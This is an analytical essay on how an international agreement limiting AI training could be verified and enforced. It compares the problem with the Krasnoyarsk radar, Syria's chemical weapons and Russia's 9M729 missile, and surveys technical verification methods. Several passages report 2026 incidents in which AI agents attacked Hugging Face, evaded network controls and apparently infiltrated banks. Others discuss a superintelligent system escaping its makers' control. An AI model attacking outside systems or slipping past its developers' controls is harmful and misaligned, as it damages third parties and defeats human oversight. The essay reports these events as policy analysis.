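Controls on chips could limit the damage, because a model cannot do anything until somebody runs it. A government with the weights but only a few chips could run only a few copies of the model. That might be enough to design one weapon or break into one network, but probably not to automate a large research programme. The agreement would have to keep restricting chips for as long as that government's copy of the weights remained dangerous, and nobody would know when to stop because they would not know whether the copy still existed.

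### Whether one breach would decide anything

This picture may be too pessimistic. Nitze argued that hidden missiles are of little use without visible testing and training. Krass similarly argued that cheating gives an advantage only if the breach is militarily substantial and stays secret until the violator uses what it has gained.

Irreversible harm might also come well after an AI model is finished. The owner would have to test the model, connect it to other systems and find enough chips to run many copies. The owner would probably also have to train further models and build weapons or factories to gain a lasting advantage. If this work took six months after a 29-day training run, T would be 209 days, and the chance of detection in time would rise from zero to 95%.

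That calculation assumes that the later work is as visible as the earlier work. Monitors could see factories and weapons tests, but they might not see a model being used for research inside the same building. If D rose to a year, the chance would fall to 39%. A violator could also use a model for cyberattacks or intelligence analysis without training troops or building bases, so Nitze's argument would fit software less well than it fit missiles.

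Some harms could begin before anyone decided to use the model, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. That attack was limited, and Hugging Face recovered. But if nobody could contain a superintelligent system once it was running, the breach would be complete when training ended, or earlier if the system became dangerous during training. The later steps of deployment would then give other governments no extra time.

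The reply is therefore strongest for ordinary military uses, which take time to build up. It is weaker for a model that can help a small group make a biological weapon, because a single use could cause irreversible harm, and it doesn't work for a system that escapes its makers' control.

### How long an AI lead would last

When a breach does not cause a catastrophe by itself, the danger depends on how long the violator stays ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if only the United States stopped developing more advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

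Actual releases suggest leads of similar length. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding tests. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949, even though Soviet spies had obtained details of the bomb's design, and it did not give the United States permanent dominance.

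These cases may understate the lead from a secret breach. DeepSeek knew that o1 worked and could study its answers, while rivals of a hidden project would not know there was anything to copy. Under a ban, they would also have stopped advancing, so a project that stayed hidden for a year would gain a full year on them. They could quickly make up some of that lead if they still had many monitored chips, since a million of them could repeat a 10^25 run in seven hours. But they would first have to learn the method, and resuming training would bring back the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

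The lead would last much longer if AI systems could do most of the research on their successors. If a project was six months ahead and then worked three times as fast as its rivals, it would make 18 months of ordinary progress in the next six months, and its lead would grow to 18 months. Scher and colleagues think that such a feedback loop could produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. They cite experts whose median forecasts for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. The loop could slow down if progress depended on chips or experiments that the AI systems could not speed up.

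War on the Rocks explains how this uncertainty affects a possible bargain. If both governments expect leads to be temporary, each may want an agreement to declare large training runs, because advance warning would save it from catching up in an emergency. Such an agreement would let development continue, so it is weaker than a limit on what either side may build. If a lead could become permanent, the rival would need warning most, but the government in front would lose by giving any and would have little reason to take part.

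Nobody has observed a lead in AI that compounded in this way, so governments would have to set up monitoring without knowing whether one would. Panda argues that the more serious a technology's possible consequences, the harder governments find it to leave worst cases out of their planning. A government that planned for a permanent lead would want to find the chips before any run began, which would require seeing inside more of its rival's buildings.

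## Whether states will accept the inspections that hidden breaches require

Inspecting a rival's buildings usually requires the rival's consent. Adversaries seldom give it, even though an agreement would save both sides the cost of an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states refuse because inspectors who can confirm that a base has no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state could end that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

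### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it, and an agreement between them has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the chance of catching a cheat must be high enough to deter cheating. The security requirement is that whatever else the inspectors learn must not help their government so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Giving inspectors more access makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

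Suppose a state with no inspectors on its soil has a 10% chance a year of being caught, and each site it opens adds five percentage points. In the earlier example with g = 5L, deterrence required a detection rate of 56%, so the state would have to open ten sites. If its generals think opening more than six would show an enemy where to strike, there will be no agreement, even if both governments want one. With g = L, the threshold is 11%, and opening one site is enough.

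If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible in this model, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, the other side would discover a breach at once and could respond as fast as it could have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. The earlier formula was less favorable to agreement when g was large because the cheat gained a full year on a rival that was keeping its promise. That formula may be a better fit for a halt to AI training, since a country that had stopped training would already be behind when it began to respond.

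Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the security office that guarded him and had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was backing plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. Their conclusion seems too confident, because the United States had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

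Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies could see a battleship under construction, but only inspectors could tell whether an aircraft factory was secretly supplying an air force. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed its dangerously low stocks of war material, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The faith in spies was partly misplaced, since the United States missed many of Japan's naval violations. The British Admiralty, however, had expected to miss small excesses in tonnage.

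The INF talks show that negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final treaty let inspectors watch the gates of one missile plant in each country. At the Soviet plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

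### Missile silos, fermenters and data centers

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rate 24 military technologies on two properties that affect how hard the trade-off is. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they see more that has nothing to do with the agreement when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on technologies that combine low distinguishability with high integration, which they call a "dead zone".

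| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Breadth of use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Easy since the 1970s | Narrow | Treaties, at first checked only by satellite |
| Nuclear material and reactors | Hard | Narrow | Treaties with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology | Hard | Narrow in armies, wide in industry | A ban without inspectors |
| Drones, cyber weapons | Hard | Wide | Almost no agreements |
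| AI clusters | Easy for the largest buildings, hard for the work inside | Wide | None yet |

The last row is an extrapolation, because Vaynman and Volpe rated weapons and their delivery vehicles, not components such as chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places AI clusters uneasily between silos and biotechnology. A cluster is a large industrial installation, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and spies. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask for an inventory of the chips and records of how heavily they were used. From these, inspectors would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were.

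Governments accept about 240 inspections a year at chemical plants, even though the industry supplies much of the economy, so wide civilian use does not make inspections impossible. But a chemical inspector can take a sample without learning how the plant keeps its costs down, while the record of an AI training run contains much of what a competitor would want to steal.

### Three inspections or seven

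Governments that accept inspections in principle still have to agree on how many are enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were close to agreeing to ban all nuclear tests. Washington wanted to inspect some sites where seismographs had recorded tremors that might have been tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans, who had first asked for many more, wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures. Khrushchev complained that American envoys had led him to think three would be enough, and he saw inspections as an opening for spies. The treaty that followed in August did not cover underground tests, and the two countries later conducted more than a thousand of them.

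Neither number came from seismology. Suppose 50 tremors a year were ambiguous and one was a test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven a 14% chance, although inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. By the earlier thresholds, seven inspections would deter a state for which g = L but three would not, and neither would come close to deterring one for which g = 5L. Seismology therefore could not settle the choice, because it depended on what a hidden test was worth.

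The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argued in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that technical evidence narrows the range of plausible answers, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable, and some of them exploit the doubt. In the long dispute over decoupling, which means muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a cavity, opponents of a test ban assumed the best conditions for cheating and treated any remaining chance of it as a reason to reject the ban. Daley expects the same over AI limits, where some objectors will point out real defects and others will demand the impossible in order to defeat the agreement.

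Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics less weight. They think hawks can block agreements only because the inspections needed to satisfy them would reveal more than the other side could accept. Both explanations fit the 1963 test-ban talks, when Moscow feared espionage and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would ratify a treaty with fewer inspections.

### Showing compliance and nothing else

Engineers hope to do for AI what the sensor did at the missile plant, in three main ways.

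The simplest method is to have each chip sign a record of its own work. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, which uses it to sign a statement of, for example, the hash of the program it is running and the number of operations it has performed. An inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records without seeing the data. Some chips can already sign statements about their own software. But in 2025 academic researchers extracted signing keys from Intel server processors with equipment costing under $1,000, in an attack called TEE.fail, and governments have much better laboratories. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that instead records fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

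Checks on where chips are could come sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for ways to enforce American export controls within about a year by checking each chip's location, user and use. To check location, a trusted server can time a chip's reply to a signal. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that such methods could later help to monitor international agreements. China might object to such checks. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door.

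Inspectors could learn more by rerunning a sample of the declared work. The developer saves the model's weights at, say, 10,000 points during training, along with the data used between them, and gives the inspectors a hash of each record so that any later changes can be detected. The inspectors choose stretches at random, and a computer repeats them to check whether they produce the declared weights, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. If 5% of the stretches were false, repeating 60 would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one and would use 0.6% of the original computing. If only one stretch were false, the same sample would have a 0.6% chance of finding it. The method is therefore much better at detecting large deceptions than the small changes that can remove a model's safeguards.

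Anyone who repeats the work to check it needs the weights, the code and the data. Harack and colleagues propose running these checks in a data center that both sides have verified, without disclosing the inputs, and installing simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers. Lawfare points out that both sides can read a program line by line to confirm that it keeps nothing, but they cannot make a human inspector forget. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the software approach by inspecting code together and running it on one another's private data. They were willing partners, so nobody was trying to defeat the system.

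The most ambitious method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and you say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. This convinces him without revealing which ball is which colour. A developer could in principle use a mathematical version to prove that a model with a given hash came from an approved training program, while keeping the model secret.

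Such proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. A model with 70 billion weights is 7,000 times larger, and its training takes many steps.

In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly reviewed methods for verifying frontier AI in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treat them as complementary. They report that the methods vary in maturity and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Amodo, which builds verification tools and so has a commercial interest in them, says in *AI Verification is needed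 for the US & China to pace AI development* that it still needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most. Some schemes also depend on supporting tools, such as power monitors and ways to prove that an operator has erased data. None of these methods would find chips in a hidden facility.

### Requiring proof of safety first

Governments could instead require proof of safety in advance, as the post on the OECD's site proposes. Industrial regulators do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough to operate. Britain has required one from offshore oil platform operators since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would apply a similar principle to the whole field of AI, halting dangerous advances until development could proceed without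 catastrophic risk.

This makes access easier to get, because a developer that wants a licence has a reason to grant it. It also means that unresolved doubt counts against the developer. But developers of large language models probably cannot supply such proof yet, according to the post on the OECD's site. Scher and Thiergart think that an ideal agreement might rest on international approval of safety cases. They used compute limits instead because AI safety science is too undeveloped to specify what a safety case should contain.

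A safety case for a frontier model would also raise the problem of access between rivals, because it would describe how the developer built and tested the model. The United States would be very unlikely to send one to China. Each government could have its own regulator judge its developers' safety cases, but the other government would then have to trust that regulator. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address this problem.

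Existing rules provide little basis for inspections inside AI laboratories. China's regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, the analyst Poe Zhao writes in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express). No Chinese rule provides for independent evaluators to stay inside a laboratory during training. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed such evaluators, but American law does not require them.

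### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Suppose a government sends its rival monthly reports on how many of its chips are working. Each report is harmless on its own, but an analyst with good AI tools could combine a year of them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. Fearing this, the government sends less information. The rival is then less sure that the government is complying, and its hawks demand more access, which makes the government more afraid of spying. Better AI tools improve detection but also increase suspicion, and the government has to consider what future tools might find in the stored reports.

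Under Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, the monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the inspectors collected and kept. He admits that whether this could work against a hostile state is conjecture, and he offers no case in which the whole cycle has occurred. Better satellites had the opposite effect, making the first strategic arms agreement possible. But nobody had to consent to a satellite passing overhead, so Daley's worry applies mainly to monitoring that needs permission.

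Panda and McKeon agree that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political rather than technical. They advise against planning for the worst case, because a government that insists on ruling out every possible evasion will reject agreements that would leave it safer. Coe and Vaynman's model supports this advice, since no agreement in it needs perfect monitoring. The advice is easier to follow for an agreement to declare large training runs than for a ban on superintelligence, whose supporters want it because they think the worst case is unacceptable.

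Panda and McKeon also want experts to begin technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, seismologists from East and West who began meeting in Geneva in 1976. They designed a worldwide monitoring network and ran trials of it, even in years when nobody was negotiating a complete test ban. When talks opened in 1994, negotiators could take over much of the design, and they finished the treaty in under three years.

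The second precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Each team laid a cable beside the other side's device and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The results helped settle the long dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, and the treaty that set the limit took effect in 1990, sixteen years after the two governments signed it.

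Neither precedent proves that technical work creates political will. The experiment took place months after the INF Treaty was signed, when Mikhail Gorbachev had already accepted foreign inspectors. The seismologists needed two decades, but a limit on training compute might be obsolete in two years, so Daley wants short rounds of testing that experts can revise as the technology changes.

Mistrust is also high at present, and sceptics in each country suspect that an AI agreement would favour the other. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that China may see proposals to limit AI as a covert way to contain it, and that it hesitates to offer transparency. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that a slowdown would help China catch up. It also says that counting and capping AI like a weapon is a category error, because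 AI is a general-purpose technology.

IFP, another American think tank, wants Washington to use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before either side needs them. Experts from both countries could begin by trying to cheat the chip reports and the rerun checks on a small cluster with nothing secret on it, so neither government would have to open a working data center.

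## Breaches that were detected, and what followed

Even if two rivals accepted inspections, inspectors who found a breach could only report it. Iklé doubted that governments would then do much. Three breaches of arms-control rules and the AI break-ins of 2026 allow a rough test of his view. For each, the record shows who saw the breach, how strong the evidence was, how the accused replied and what consequences they faced.

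### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. Large radars took longer to build than any other part of such a defence, so the negotiators restricted them. Article VI(b) allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. From there a radar could warn of incoming missiles but could not easily direct interceptors over the interior.

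In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge radar that had been under construction for several years near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The nearest border, with Mongolia, was about 750 kilometres away, and the radar faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the late discovery to cloud and the long northern nights.

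The Soviet government answered that the radar tracked objects in space, a purpose for which the treaty exempted large radars. Photographs showed the radar's location and orientation, but only the Soviet government knew for certain what it was for. Soviet officials also made counter-charges. One brief, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, complained about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland.

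In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the American arms-control analyst Michael Krepon gives the likely reason for the breach, relying on a book by two former Soviet experts. A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure, and the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk because it was cheaper. If that is right, the Soviet Union broke the treaty to save on building costs rather than to prepare the nationwide defence that Washington feared. In the earlier notation, g was small, so even a modest expected penalty should have deterred the planners, who apparently expected none.

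Soviet officials privately knew the complaint was correct. In an internal note from December 1986, Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the article because its antenna faced inward.

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US House of Representatives visit the radar site for four hours with staff and two scientists, one of them Thomas Cochran. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports that the visitors took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. They found shoddy work, no protection against a nuclear blast and at least two years of construction remaining. They concluded that the radar would probably never direct a missile defence and did not violate the ABM Treaty "at this time".

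The State Department rejected the finding and was right on the main point. A badly built radar that could not direct interceptors could still be an early-warning radar in the wrong place, as Katayev had admitted less than nine months earlier. The satellite photograph was better evidence of the breach than the visit, because the rule concerned the radar's location and the direction it faced.

Over the next two years the Soviet Union gradually asked for less in return for removing the radar. It had first wanted the United States to dismantle its own radars in Greenland and England. In July 1988 it asked instead for the United States to promise to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That October Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn the site into an international space research centre.

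Washington refused each offer. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the US government declared that it could not conclude agreements on strategic arms or space weapons while the radar stood, and that it might declare a material breach, which in international law can justify suspending a treaty. According to *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a State Department memorandum by Nitze and Timbie from September 1988, the transmitting antenna, the receiving antenna and the buildings that held them had to be removed, but the power supply could stay. This was meant to ensure that rebuilding the radar would take as long as the negotiators of 1972 had assumed.

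In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders, though Katayev's note suggests that some party officials had known for almost three years. Demolition began in May 1990, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

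Critics in the 1980s complained that the Soviet Union was going unpunished. By early 1985 the Reagan administration had publicly accused Moscow of 14 certain or possible violations, but the Pentagon had not asked for money to offset any of them. Some officials wanted the United States to respond with violations of its own. In 1986 Ronald Reagan stopped observing the unratified SALT II treaty, partly because of Soviet violations. But in December 1987 he signed the INF Treaty while the Krasnoyarsk radar was still standing.

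The Soviet Union was still punished in effect. It had paid for a radar that it never finished, had to pay again to demolish it, and had to admit a breach after six years of denial. This left it worse off than if it had obeyed the treaty, which is what Iklé thought violators should expect. No foreign government fined it or imposed sanctions over the radar, so its losses came from having to give the radar up.

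Accounts differ on why Moscow gave way. The American compliance report for 1990, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, credits Washington's "uncompromising demand" for strict adherence. Krepon stresses that Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic forces. Stefanovich (2020) thinks a main reason was Soviet fear that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which would have allowed Reagan's space-based missile defences.

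These explanations fit together. Threats to leave a treaty are often empty, but this one was believable because some American officials would have been glad to leave, and it mattered because the Soviet Union badly wanted the United States to stay. Ustinov's death in 1984 also helped, because Gorbachev and Shevardnadze could abandon the project without taking the blame for starting it.

### Syria's chemical weapons

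On 20 August 2012 Barack Obama told reporters that his view of the Syrian civil war would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". The words "a whole bunch" made this a limit of degree, though people remember it as a bright line. In June 2013 the White House announced that Bashar al-Assad's government had used gas several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people, and promised the rebels more military help. This limited response to small attacks largely fits Schelling's account of gradual violations.

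On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus, and killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. Videos of the victims spread within hours. United Nations inspectors, who were already in Damascus to investigate earlier reports, confirmed that sarin had been used. The Syrian government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels.

Obama prepared to strike, but the British parliament voted on 29 August against taking part. Two days later Obama decided to ask Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, said that Assad could avoid a strike by giving up all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea the same day and agreed on a plan with the United States within a week. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried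 the last of the declared stock out of the country in June 2014, ten months after the chemical attack.

The attacks continued, at first mainly with chlorine. On 4 April 2017 an aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the aircraft had flown from, but Syrian aircraft were using the base again almost at once.

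The evidence in this case was unusually good, partly because Syria had surrendered sarin ingredients under the 2013 deal. Investigators in Salisbury had no comparable sample. In 2015 the Security Council had created a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW that was allowed to name culprits. Its investigators compared the surrendered ingredients with samples from Khan Shaykhun and found that the sarin had most likely come from Syria's original stock. In October 2017 they held the Syrian government responsible.

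Investigators named Syria as the culprit, but the Security Council did not penalize it. In February 2017 Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over earlier chlorine attacks. Russia then vetoed three attempts to extend the joint investigation, which ended that November. The Council had promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke the deal, but any measure needed a new vote, which Syria's ally Russia could veto. The later Iran deal provided for automatic sanctions instead.

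A chlorine attack on Douma, another Damascus suburb, killed about 40 people on 7 April 2018. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites they linked to the chemical programme. No later attack on that scale is known. The strikes may be part of the reason, but by then the government had recaptured most of Damascus's suburbs and had less use for gas there.

OPCW members also found a way around the veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they took away Syria's vote. That penalty was slight compared with the two rounds of missile strikes the Syrian government had already survived.

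The OPCW said in 2023 that it could not treat Syria's chemical weapons declaration as accurate and complete, but it could not search freely under Assad, whose government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors working with the new government found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June the new government added the munitions, a production plant and two storage sites to the declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

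In July the OPCW restored Syria's vote, and in August it verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. Eighteen suspects, some of them senior officers, are in custody. The search continues. In early November a team identified equipment that Assad's forces had probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Land mines and destroyed records have slowed the work.

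Obama told *The Atlantic* in 2016 that he was proud of having stepped back from a strike. His defenders argue that bombing could not have removed the arsenal and might have released nerve agent, while the deal removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals without military force. Those chemicals could otherwise have been captured by the extremist groups that overran much of Syria in 2014. Leon Panetta, who had served as Obama's defence secretary, told the same magazine that a president who draws a red line and does not enforce it damages American credibility. Critics add that the deal made Assad a necessary partner and left him able to gas people for years.

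Each side is right about one of two aims, disarming Syria and stopping attacks. The deal did far more to disarm Syria than the strikes of 2017 and 2018, which are not known to have destroyed any large stock, but it did much less to stop attacks. Nobody knows how much Assad kept. If his declaration had covered 95% of the real stock, about 68 tonnes would have been left, and the attack on Khan Shaykhun took only one bomb. The deal also depended on the threat of a strike, even though Obama might not have won the vote in Congress. Assad and his Russian allies could not be sure that Congress would refuse, and giving up most of the stock was less risky than waiting to find out.

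### A missile that outsiders could not check

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the INF Treaty banned (Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*). American officials at first gave no name, picture or flight data for the missile, to protect their sources.

The director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, offered a fuller explanation only in November 2018. He said that Russia had fired the 9M729 missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, a test the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. He said Russia had then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Either test could pass as legal on its own, but using one missile for both breached the treaty. A satellite might record both launches without showing that the missile was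 the same. NATO governments, which had access to some of the intelligence, accepted the charge.

Russia replied that the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres, and displayed a launcher and a missile container in January 2019. It also accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. Russia kept the 9M729. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing it at his country, so outsiders may now have wreckage to examine, six years after the treaty ended.

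The US threat to leave the treaty was believable this time too, but it frightened Russia much less than it had frightened Gorbachev. Vladimir Putin and senior officers had talked of leaving the INF Treaty as early as 2000 (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). Krepon guesses that the General Staff had never accepted Gorbachev's concessions and wanted the missiles back. When Donald Trump withdrew, Russia could keep its missile and share the blame for the treaty's end.

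### The AI companies after the break-ins

The AI companies imposed the quickest consequences on themselves. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it paused more training after another agent evaded its network controls in September. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training for several weeks. These pauses delayed the companies' work, but each chose what to stop and decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

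Members of Congress asked for more information than the companies had published. Representative Greg Casar wrote in a letter from his office that OpenAI's reply of 31 August was insufficient because it omitted the agents' logs. Senator Josh Hawley called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after noticing that agents were misbehaving, and asked it to answer 16 questions by 1 October (Reuters' *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*). In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that the agents' conduct could be considered a federal crime. He also objected to the limits that OpenAI had set on its outside investigators.

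A criminal case might be difficult because the main American computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff intended the attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may not have to show intent. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). That reading would make it easier to hold a company responsible for what its agents did.

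The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. That same day, Anthropic applied to list its shares on the stock market to raise money, and warned investors that the investigation might bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

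The FTC's inquiry also covers METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request. The agency says it is looking at the whole industry, but the companies named in these reports are the two that published the most about their own breaches. Google, which had kept its three breaches quiet, was not named. If regulators act mainly on what companies disclose, other companies may learn to disclose less.

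A duty to report would reduce this problem, because failing to report would itself be a breach. A federal task force that Ferguson helps lead has ordered AI companies to report incidents immediately, and Australia has promised a similar rule. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it has no legal force.

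State governments went further in November, when California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies because AI agents had apparently infiltrated banks (Thomas, *Arizona investigating OpenAI, other firms over possible rogue agents*). Mayes did not name the banks or the other companies, and the investigation may not lead to charges.

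By late November no court or regulator had announced a penalty over the break-ins. Cases of this kind often take years, and the Hugging Face attack was only four months old, so the lack of a penalty is weak evidence of how the cases will end. The known break-ins had ended, but no law had forbidden OpenAI to train the model it blamed for most of the attack, and no authority is known to have made it give the model up.

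### What the remedied breaches had in common

| Case | Evidence outsiders could check | What the violator stood to lose | What became of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Its position and direction | An arms treaty it wanted and limits on American missile defences | Demolition began nearly seven years after discovery |
| Syria's stockpile in 2013 | Victims, rockets and soil samples | Aircraft, bases and perhaps power | Declared stock gone in ten months, the rest still turning up 13 years later |
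| Syria's later attacks | Samples matched to its old stock | Little, apart from two limited strikes | Attacks went on for years |
| Russia's 9M729 | Almost none while the treaty lasted | A treaty it no longer valued | Russia kept the missile |
| AI break-ins of 2026 | Victims' records, companies' own reports | Customers, investors and lawsuits | Access ended, no known penalty |

Firm proof helped but was not enough to make violators back down. Investigators knew more about the sarin at Khan Shaykhun than American officials knew about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, yet only the Soviet Union corrected its breach, by dismantling the radar. The violators who made concessions had more to lose by refusing. Gorbachev wanted a strategic arms treaty, and Assad wanted to avoid an American attack. Russia had nothing comparable at stake in 2019, and after 2013 Assad could usually rely on a Russian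 veto.

How easily a remedy could be carried out and verified also mattered. Satellites could confirm that a radar was coming down. Inspectors could watch crews destroy declared chemicals, but they could not confirm that Assad had declared everything, and nobody could confiscate a country's chlorine. After an AI breach, closing a data center would be easier to verify than deleting a model, because a developer could keep an undeclared copy, as Syria did with sarin.

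New leaders made the fullest admissions. Gorbachev's government admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty, Yeltsin admitted the Soviet germ weapons programme, and Assad's successors opened his records. Companies change their managers more easily than countries change their rulers, and courts can compel companies to hand over documents. Iklé's pessimism about what follows detection therefore applies less to OpenAI than to a government that trains a forbidden model.

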